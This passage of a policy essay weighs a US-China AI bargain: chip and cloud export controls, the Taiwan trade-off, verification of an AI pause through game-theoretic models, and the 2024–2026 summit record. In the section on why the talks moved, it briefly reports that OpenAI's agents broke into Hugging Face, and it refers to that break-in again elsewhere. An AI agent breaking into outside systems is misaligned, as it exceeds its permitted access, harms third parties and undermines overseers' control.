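Data centers that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a license, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The new rule could make rented computing power a better thing for Washington to trade than chips. Washington can't recall a chip from Shenzhen, but it could order an American company to stop renting one to a Chinese customer. McGuire made this point about cloud computing, and Mallaby objected that companies might not know which customers were Chinese. The rule requires overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies to identify their users, which should make Chinese customers somewhat easier to spot. An offer to license more rented computing power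 for as long as Beijing kept dangerous models closed would be safer than an offer of chips. It would also be worth less to Beijing, which knows how quickly Washington could cut off access.

Concern for the trade truce may already be weakening the export controls. In November Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, Washington gave up some of its leverage on AI to preserve the trade truce, without any negotiation.

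### Taiwan

In 2015, Charles Glaser proposed that the United States give up something much larger, its commitment to defend Taiwan, in exchange for Chinese concessions in the maritime disputes and on America's military role in East Asia. He thought this would make war less likely and ease the two countries' military competition. China builds forces to keep the American navy away from Taiwan, and Americans see those forces as a threat to their whole position in Asia.

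Critics object that allies would stop believing American promises. Glaser answered that the United States has much greater interests in Japan than in Taiwan, so abandoning Taiwan need not mean abandoning Japan. This is reasonable, but Japan would have to trust the United States to act on that difference. China could also take back its side of the bargain more easily, because it could revive a maritime claim at any time, while the United States could hardly restore Taiwan's independence from Beijing once Taiwan had lost it.

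Taiwan is also a democracy of about 23 million people, very few of whom want to unify with China soon. Beijing promised Hong Kong a high degree of autonomy until 2047, then imposed a national security law in 2020 that crushed the city's opposition. Taiwanese voters have good reason to expect something similar after unification. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 also commits the United States to supply the island with defensive arms, and a president could not formally end that commitment without Congress.

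Taiwan's chip industry has become a far more important objection since 2015. The island's largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. If Beijing gained control of TSMC's factories in working order, it could overcome much of the shortage McGuire describes. Keeping them running might be difficult, since they need constant supplies and maintenance from American, Dutch and Japanese companies. But even if the factories stopped working, the United States would lose most of its own supply of advanced AI chips.

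Fear of AI strengthens Glaser's case in one way. If an AI race could turn a Taiwan crisis into a nuclear war, removing the cause of the crisis becomes more valuable.

But an AI agreement would probably depend on controlling chips, which Mallaby regards as one of the few ways governments can control the technology. If the United States gave up Taiwan to get such an agreement, it might lose much of its power to enforce the agreement. Beijing would also have better access to chips if it later broke its promises on AI. On balance, AI makes Glaser's bargain more dangerous as long as the world depends on Taiwan's factories. The bargain would become less dangerous as companies built more of the most advanced factories elsewhere, though this would not help the people of Taiwan.

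### Countries outside the room

Japan would benefit from Glaser's terms in one way, because China would have to settle the two countries' dispute over the Senkaku Islands peacefully. But Japan might then face Chinese forces on Taiwan, about 70 miles from its westernmost island. A deal over chips would be easier for Tokyo to accept, and Japanese equipment makers might welcome one. They have lost sales in China because of export controls, and some U.S. senators want to force Japan and the Netherlands to match American limits on Chinese chipmakers.

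South Korea's interests are also divided. Samsung and SK Hynix own large chip factories in China and need American permission to equip them, so looser controls would help both companies. But South Korea relies on the United States for protection against the North. If Washington abandoned Taiwan, more South Koreans would want their own nuclear weapons. Wu Xinbo fears that if South Korea built them, Japan would too.

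Europe would have to concede more under Mallaby's plan than under Glaser's. The French company Mistral, which releases open-weight models, would have to stop releasing powerful ones. European governments would also have to let others monitor their largest data centers. In return, they could get advanced models and adapt them to their own languages and cultures. Mallaby is confident that they would sign, because everyone outside China depends on American chips, customers or investors. He expects the Dutch company ASML, which makes essential chipmaking machines, to comply "with U.S. coercion."

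This may be realistic, but a government that signs under pressure has good reason to look for a way out. The more often Washington used its control of chips to dictate terms, the more Europe would want its own supply. Goldsmith doubts that an agreement between two countries could have powerful effects on all the others, or that anyone could set one up quickly enough. The rivalry already burdens some countries. Malaysian and Brazilian companies now need American licenses for advanced chips because Washington fears that some of the chips would end up in China.

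Russia has no leading AI company and would depend on others for chips, so it could do little to win an AI race. It could still make a bargain harder to keep, for instance by sheltering hackers who used stolen models. It also benefits from the hostility between the United States and China, which makes China value Russia's friendship more. A settlement might leave Russia isolated, and an agreement that put superintelligence in American and Chinese hands might make it fear for its nuclear deterrent. Russia would have good reasons to oppose a bargain even if it believed AI was dangerous.

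### Paying with other people's freedom

The moral objection to trading away Taiwan is that Americans would make themselves safer by sacrificing the freedom of the Taiwanese. Americans have the right to give up their lead in AI or their companies' profits, because those belong to them.

Defenders of the trade can rightly say that it would also protect the people of Taiwan, who would die in an AI catastrophe along with everyone else. But the Taiwanese would give up far more than anyone else for the same protection. Suppose the deal lowered everyone's chance of dying by 1 percentage point and made the Taiwanese 20 points more likely to lose their freedom. Someone in Taipei who considered losing their freedom a fifth as bad as dying would want their chance of dying to fall by more than 4 points, so they could reasonably refuse a deal that someone in Chicago would gladly accept.

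The reply is much stronger if the danger is very large and no smaller concession would reduce it. If a deal cut the chance of catastrophe from 30 to 10 percent, many Taiwanese might accept it. Few people claim that abandoning Taiwan would reduce the risk that much. Washington could also offer concessions on chips, tariffs and rented computing power first, and would have a weak excuse for sacrificing Taiwan if it had not.

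Glaser's supporters could add that ending the American commitment might save Taiwanese lives, because a war over Taiwan would devastate the island. But the Taiwanese could avoid that war today by accepting Beijing's rule, and they have chosen to live with the risk. If the danger from AI might change their minds, Washington should ask them before it offers Beijing anything.

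## Whether the promises could be checked and kept

A promise to stop building more powerful AI needs thorough checking, because a few months of secret work might leave the cheater too strong to punish. Suppose a country could gain a decisive lead with six months of secret work, while its rival would need five months to discover the cheating and two more to restart its own program. The rival would find out a month before the cheater finished, too late to catch up.

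RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a short lead matters more if AI research speeds up. If Fearon is right that a secure nuclear arsenal would protect the slower country anyway, that country could still punish the cheater late. But a government that expects AI to be decisive will not want to count on that.

### Why states refuse inspectors

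Foreign inspectors who could go anywhere in a country at any time would almost certainly notice a large violation. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom allow such inspections, even though they spend about 2 percent of the world's output on their armed forces. In their model, two states could always reach a deal if inspections were perfect and did no harm, however tempting it was to cheat. A cheater would gain nothing from having signed, because its rival would see the violation at once and respond as quickly as it would have without a treaty.

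Inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. When it is severe, no level of inspection meets both conditions.

Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. They needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of an agency that both hid weapons programs and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. The case is good evidence that a state with no banned weapons may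 still refuse inspections. Coe and Vaynman's claim that the war would not have happened without the trade-off is much harder to establish.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or aircraft. Spies could count the warships in the dockyards, but broader limits would have required inspections, which Britain resisted because they would have exposed how weak its defenses were.

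In the INF talks, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere," then decided it could not let Soviet inspectors into its most sensitive sites. The final treaty allowed much narrower access. Fujimoto and Benz explain that inspectors also used a detector that distinguished types of missile by the neutrons they gave off. Inspectors could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without learning the technical details of the others.

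An AI data center would be harder to inspect safely than a missile factory. The same chips can answer customers' questions or train a new model, so inspectors who want to rule out a secret training run must find out what the chips are doing. If they read the code, they may learn the company's best research ideas. They might also get access to the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copied the weights would have the model itself, whereas a Soviet inspector could not acquire an American missile by looking at it. Inspectors could also discover weak points in a data center's power supply or cooling, which would help a government planning sabotage.

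China is behind in AI, so it would probably gain more from copying American weights than the United States would from copying Chinese ones. But inspections can reveal more about a closed state than about an open one, because outsiders know less about it beforehand. The trade-off between verification and secrecy is fairly mild when inspectors count chips, especially in privately owned buildings, and severe when they read code.

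### What inspectors could establish

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the parties to MIRI's draft treaty do not trust each other, so the treaty relies heavily on verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how a government could check where chips are, whether anyone is using them for a large training run, and whether the model it tests is the genuine one. A ban on research would need further checks.

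| What a government wants to know | What it could do now | What needs further research |
|---|---|---|
| Are the declared chips where their owner says? | Send inspectors to count them and install cameras | Chips that report their own location and resist tampering |
| Are those chips training a large model? | Send inspectors with extensive access to the chips and the code | Secure hardware that checks the work without exposing it, and data centers that both sides trust to rerun samples |
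| Is the model it tests the one in use? | Very little that would stop a determined government from cheating | Chips that can keep the weights secret during a test, and better tests |
| Is anyone doing banned research? | Interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and review training on monitored chips | Reliable ways to confirm which data trained a model |

Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they describe need years of development, but that greater access can often make up for missing technology. Greater access can do this for detecting cheating, but the trade-off leads states to refuse it. The more promising ideas work like the INF detector. For example, engineers could restrict how much data passes between small groups of chips. Each group could still run a model to answer customers' questions, but the groups could not work together efficiently on a large training run, and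 inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology.

Similar methods can locate chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes site visits as established but invasive. A newer, less intrusive method times how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough answer means the chip is nearby. Washington could first try such methods on its own export controls, to learn whether they work before an agreement depends on them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes inspections as usable today, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

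These methods work only on chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that governments could monitor declared chips and track new ones fairly well, because few companies make them. Undeclared chips are the weak point, and they will become a more serious problem as algorithms improve. The paper also leaves open how governments should respond to a violation.

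Limits on research have the same weakness. Inspectors could review the code for every training run on monitored chips, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) accepts that this would not stop progress in a secret data center. Companies would also have to hand over some of their most valuable secrets. The INF detector could tell one type of missile from another, but no instrument can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. Inspectors might therefore establish that a model used less computing power than the limit without being able to establish that it was safe.

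Researchers from the United States and China have begun to work on these problems together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss checking promises through oversight, technical proof and computing infrastructure. They say some of these methods are much more developed than others, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing.

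### How long a pause could last

Even good monitoring might not sustain a pause for long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement in which two countries stop making their AI more capable for 36 months but continue safety research. The follower starts six months behind the leader and at first gets 81 percent of its progress by absorbing the leader's advances and the rest from its own research. If the leader stopped and the follower secretly continued, the follower would have less to absorb as the gap closed, so catching up would take 12 months instead of six.

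The leader therefore has at most 12 months to discover the cheating and restart. That time shrinks as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding computing power, which Gan assumes doubles every six months. The visible gap between the countries stays the same, but a secret program that began after a year would have far more computing power to close it than one that began on the first day, and would catch up in 8.6 months. One that began after two years would need only 5.7 months.

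Gan then adds a game in which the leader proposes an amount of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, they race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then chooses whether to pause or secretly advance. If only one advances, the other may find out in time, and can then restart its program or keep waiting.

In Gan's example, a pause that both countries keep is worth 2.5 to each, before the cost of monitoring. A successful secret advance is worth 3.2, a race is worth 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.6. A government that discovers cheating will end its own pause, because racing is better than waiting, and the cheater then gets 1.0 too. Cheating is no longer attractive once the chance of discovery in time reaches about 32 percent, because the cheater's expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or roughly the 2.5 from complying.

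As the time to respond shrinks, the two countries need more monitoring to keep that chance at 32 percent. Each will give up at most 1.5 for this monitoring, which is the difference in value between a pause and a race.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret program needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
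| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, and from then on both governments would rather race than bear it. If monitoring cost half as much, they could cooperate through month 31.8. By then, a new secret program could not catch up before the pause was due to end. If monitoring cost twice as much, the cost would be about 1.7 on the first day, and neither government would sign.

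If a government needed two months to restart its program after discovering cheating, cooperation would be possible only until month 10.9. If both countries also promised to do the same safety research and could verify it, they could continue until month 25.5. But if the follower had as much computing power as the leader and was still six months behind, it could catch up within 4.4 months of the start, and there would be no deal at the original cost of monitoring. Selling China more chips in return for a pause could therefore make the pause harder to keep.

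A 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a government that cheated anyway would still have a 68 percent chance of going undetected. The two countries would need about six times as much monitoring to cut that chance to 10 percent, which would cost far more than the pause was worth to them.

Fear of AI can also weaken the threat to restart. The example above assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but Gan's simulations of AI development produce a figure of 80 percent. At that level of risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so the follower would have no reason to fear discovery. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4.

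Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring to illustrate the argument, so the dates are not forecasts. The underlying point that growing computing power leaves less time to respond is more robust. The model omits false alarms and doesn't let either country change how fast it adds chips. It also treats falling behind during the pause as a strategic defeat, although in Gan's simulation the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first.

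The model includes the expense of monitoring but not the risk of exposing secrets. Suppose inspections also caused each government a loss of 0.3 from exposed secrets, whatever happened afterward. Each would then pay at most 1.2 for monitoring, and cooperation would last about 12 months instead of 19. Plan A calls for a pause of about five years, so on these figures it would need much cheaper monitoring, slower growth in computing power, or both.

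### When the limits should end

Governments that agree to limit AI will want to know what would end the limits, because they would be giving up the benefits of better systems. Finke notes that the lack of an agreed answer may hinder a deal. If a treaty has no exit clause, international law generally allows a state to leave only with the consent of all the other members. A government that came to believe the danger had passed would then have to persuade the other members or break its promise.

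None of the arms control and environmental agreements that Finke surveyed specifies what would count as success and end the treaty. Most instead set rules for leaving early. Several arms control treaties allow a country to leave after "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but the United States and some other countries still regard it as violating the treaty.

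The obvious end conditions for an AI agreement all have drawbacks. If it ended on a fixed date, companies could spend the last months preparing to race. If it ended after a period without AI accidents, a country that wanted to keep the limits could cause one. If it ended when experts agreed that the danger was low enough, the limits would follow the actual danger most closely, but nobody has settled what evidence those experts would need.

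Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest major AI data center took to build. The plan postpones the hardest decision, which is reasonable when so much is uncertain. But five years is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example.

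An end date can also limit what a government gains by cheating on a pause. On Gan's figures, a follower that advanced undetected from the first day of an 11-month pause would still be slightly behind when the leader restarted. The two governments could agree on a series of short pauses, but each would have to be shorter than the last as computing power grew, and either government could refuse to renew.

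### Would better relations help?

Supporters of a broad settlement expect better relations to make cheating less tempting. In Gan's game, a fairly small change in motives could matter as much as a large improvement in monitoring technology. If the two governments feared each other less, so that a successful secret advance was worth 2.8 to each instead of 3.2, a 17 percent chance of discovery would be enough to deter cheating. The pause could then last as long as it would if monitoring cost half as much.

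Better relations could also make inspections safer to accept. Chinese leaders would have less reason than Saddam to fear American inspectors if they believed Washington was not trying to undermine them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that, because of competition, worries about intent, access and verification could disrupt even talks on AI safety. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders accepted inspections partly because they had concluded that their military's secrecy was mostly hiding waste and incompetence.

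It is less certain whether better relations would make cheating easier to detect. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier for other countries to monitor, but China could become friendlier without becoming more open. The informal transparency Wright describes depends on journalists, visiting researchers and employees who can talk freely. A neutral inspection agency might protect both sides' secrets even without friendship between them, but only if both believed that neither could penetrate it.

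Past agreements suggest that rivals don't need warm relations if they can monitor each other well enough. Coe and Vaynman argue that better satellites explain why SALT I succeeded in 1972 when a proposed missile freeze had failed in 1964. Relations had also improved by 1972, so this comparison cannot fully separate the effect of better satellites from that of better relations. But War on the Rocks notes that rivals have managed arms control in both tense and calmer times. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman finds in her 2026 book that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can also make agreements possible.

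A broad bargain might make an AI agreement harder to enforce. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank skeptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. The delay in restricting exports to Megaspeed may be a recent example. If a pause on AI were part of a package covering trade and Taiwan, a president who accused China of running a secret data center would put the whole package at risk. China would also have more to lose by cheating, but that would deter it only if it expected the president to make the accusation.

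## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI, 2024–2026

As of early December 2026, the United States and China had not signed any bilateral agreement on AI. Their officials had discussed it in Geneva, Lima, Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and each government had published its own account of the results. Some promises appear in both governments' accounts, but others appear in only one.

The United States and China have each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted the American resolution, on safe AI, in March 2024 and the Chinese one, on helping poorer countries develop AI, that July. Neither is binding. The two countries have not agreed on similar texts outside the UN. China did not join the United States in endorsing a set of principles for military AI in Seoul in September 2024, and the United States refused to sign a declaration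 on inclusive AI that China signed in Paris in February 2025.

| Meeting and subject | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024: nuclear weapons | Humans must control the decision to use them | The same |
| Washington, September 2026: talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," with the next exchange by November | An "AI Dialogue," with the next exchange in November |
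| Washington, September 2026: accidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Washington, September 2026: terminology | Both countries will call AI "super intelligence" | Not on the list of outcomes |
| Shenzhen, November 2026: safety | Trump and Xi agreed that guardrails are good | Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control |
| Shenzhen, November 2026: armed forces | Humans must be involved in major military action | Not in the published summary |

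### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council led the American delegation with a State Department official. The White House said afterward that the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said its delegates had protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI and asked for the United Nations to lead in governing AI.

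Washington was unwilling to bargain over the chip controls, and the two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

Before the Lima statement of November 2024, the United States, Britain and France had already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, and in May an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. Xi agreed in Lima, at his last meeting with Biden. Both governments gave up little by making the promise, since neither is known to have planned to let a computer launch its missiles. The promise also doesn't cover AI that only advises, such as a system used to warn a president that an attack is under way.

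Two weeks later, Washington restricted sales of advanced memory chips to China and blacklisted about 140 more companies. Beijing responded the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Neither government withdrew the nuclear promise. In 2025 the two countries fought a trade war, and when Trump and Xi reached a truce that October, they announced no agreement on AI.

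### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

Before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the State Department had sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had also accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI from American companies.

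The two leaders nevertheless agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability," as the White House put it in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026), Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by it. She wrote that Washington was promoting deals, while Beijing was promoting a doctrine.

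Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails but signed nothing, as Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. A more hopeful analysis from Fudan University (2026) argued that the summit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, concluded in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) that the competition had not changed and that future meetings would manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts.

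Robert Wright believed the May summit had produced a formal AI dialogue, but officials did not hold a session until September. Reuters had reported on July 21 that they were planning one. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators were suspicious and thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference in July. Bessent was crediting the American lead for the talks, so people on both sides were telling their own public that the other had agreed to talk out of weakness.

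The first session of the AI dialogue took place as part of the regular trade talks, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the same talks, Bessent concentrated on setting up an incident channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The officials who negotiate tariffs were therefore also negotiating over AI.

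After Xi's visit to the United States from September 23 to 25, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). AI was seventh, between cooperation against drugs and the arrival of two giant pandas at Atlanta's zoo. The White House described the dialogue and the channel in almost the same words as the ministry, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions.

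The American name for the dialogue is misleading. It uses "super intelligence" because Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence," which he dislikes. The dialogue is about AI in general and need not deal with AI far more capable than people, so the name is not evidence that either government has come to fear such systems. The White House said both countries had agreed to use Trump's term, but Beijing's list uses "AI" throughout.

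The incident channel could be useful in a crisis, but Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each government would tell the other. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would presumably count if it crossed the border. It is much less clear whether a government would have to report a stolen model, or a test that produced a dangerous result but harmed nobody. The two militaries also had not yet concluded a memorandum on crisis communication when they agreed to do so "as soon as possible."

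Supporters of the September agreements put their hopes in the officials who would carry them out. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized." Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, was more doubtful. She said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together."

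Kreps and Wang may both be right, since a limit on training would require aggressive action but an incident channel would not. Campbell (2026) drew much the same distinction before the summit in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, calling a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but seeing an opening for cooperation on its most dangerous risks.

### Shenzhen, November 19

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had announced its new limits on chips and rented computing power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi still went to the airport to greet Trump, which he had not done for any other foreign leader.

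Trump said he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further and reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails," but did not define the term, which could mean anything from a shared test for biological weapons risk to a statement in a speech.

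Chinese state media reported no agreement on guardrails. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account, Trump names "super intelligence," along with farm products and energy, as an area for closer cooperation, while Xi uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI.

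At the wider summit that day, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A president can reject global rules and still accept a few bilateral ones, but one who thinks regulation holds back innovation will probably want those few to be weak.

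Bessent described the most specific promise from Shenzhen on American television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him in full. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions." The second version would allow a ship's defenses to shoot down a missile automatically, which the first might prohibit.

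Both versions cover much more than the Lima statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. But Bessent spoke of human involvement, a weaker commitment than the human control Biden and Xi had promised. An officer with ten seconds to approve a list of targets chosen by software would be involved but might have little control. Xinhua did not mention military AI. Beijing may well agree with Bessent's account, since Xi wants AI to stay under human control, but it has not publicly committed to his wording.

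In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between this and the military promise.

Xinhua's accounts also leave out the incident channel and the session of the AI dialogue that both governments had promised for November. The trade agreements have moved faster. The new Board of Trade first met by video on November 13, according to Ng, and a working group on agriculture was due to follow. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two countries might want to build trust by starting with something relatively easy, such as farm trade. Wu Xinbo proposed a similar sequence, and so far AI has come later, as his critics would fear.

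### Three presidents and no nuclear limits

Later that day Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi at a lakeside villa. Trump had wanted the meeting to be about denuclearization, Lotz (2026) reported in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired in February. It had allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads.

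The conditions for a nuclear agreement were in some ways much better than they are for one on AI. Nobody doubts that nuclear weapons could destroy China, Russia and the United States, American and Russian officials have spent decades learning to count them, and the three leaders were on friendly terms. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four short points. The presidents called for reform of the United Nations, promised more refined fuel, criticized international courts and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply.

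Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, welcomed the sentence about nuclear war but said, "We need much more than rhetoric." Croucher (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on the same sentence in 1985. The INF Treaty followed two years later, so an empty-sounding statement can come before a real agreement. But Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy by then, and no similar change is visible in Beijing or Moscow.

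China has long refused formal talks on nuclear limits because its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. In 2025 it had roughly 600 warheads, while they each had several thousand. A freeze would have left China permanently behind, so friendlier relations with Trump gave it no reason to accept one. China would have the same objection to a cap on AI.

Trump wants nuclear reductions, which Xi resists, while Xi asks for coordination on AI and Trump resists rules. In a package deal, Beijing could in principle accept some nuclear limits in return for American limits on AI. But the declaration leaves out AI, and Xi has called for coordination without giving anything up, so it's hard to know how much he would concede to get it.

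Reactions to the summit also showed how others might receive a great-power bargain. In the Reuters report, Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, said, "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, called the meeting a betrayal of the United States. His party had just won control of Congress, and Trump would need Democratic votes to reach the two-thirds of the Senate that a treaty requires. He could still make political agreements with Xi without the Senate, though they might not outlast his presidency.

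### Why the talks moved

Better relations probably explain why the AI talks resumed. The two governments announced nothing on AI in 2025, when they were fighting over tariffs, and held their first AI session under Trump as part of the trade talks that grew out of the truce. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September that the AI dialogue was part of building the new relationship between the two countries, according to Xinhua's Japanese service.

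Fear of AI probably did more to shape the talks than to start them. Reuters reported the planned dialogue on July 21, around the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so officials had probably begun planning before the news came out. The incident channel came two months later, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had announced slowdowns and OpenAI had called on governments to set up secure channels for sharing threats. Without the thaw there might have been no meeting at which to propose a channel, and the accidents gave both governments more reason to want one.

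The Lima statement is the main evidence that the thaw doesn't fully explain what the two governments have agreed on AI. Biden and Xi agreed on it while the United States was tightening its chip controls, and it is still the only promise about military AI that both governments have published in matching terms. It was very narrow and required both governments to give up almost nothing, which may be why they could agree on it without a thaw.

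Friction over chips helped to stall the talks in 2024 but did not stop them in 2026. Beijing received Trump warmly three days after the new restrictions, and neither government is known to have suspended the dialogue. This may be because China now cares more about AI's dangers, as Singer argues, or because it needs American chips less than it did, or at least wants to appear to. The dialogue is also easy to continue because neither side has yet had to give anything up. A proposal to limit AI training, or an accident that one side wanted to hide, would strain it much more.

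Neither government is known to have made a concession on another subject to get an agreement on AI. Trump has given Beijing things it wanted. He has called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip," and in September a White House review was still holding up a package worth more than $14 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026). In Shenzhen he said that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence, according to Xinhua, though earlier presidents had said the same. But no official has linked any of this to AI, and trade and Trump's wish for good relations with Xi are enough to explain it. In the Megaspeed case, if Trump's account is right, officials delayed a restriction on AI chips to protect the relationship, which is the reverse of making concessions elsewhere to get AI safety.

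The record so far looks more like a modest detente with some AI talks attached than a grand bargain. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they still have to settle the tariff cuts and decide what happens to the trade truce after January 10. If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue may lose its original forum, the trade talks.
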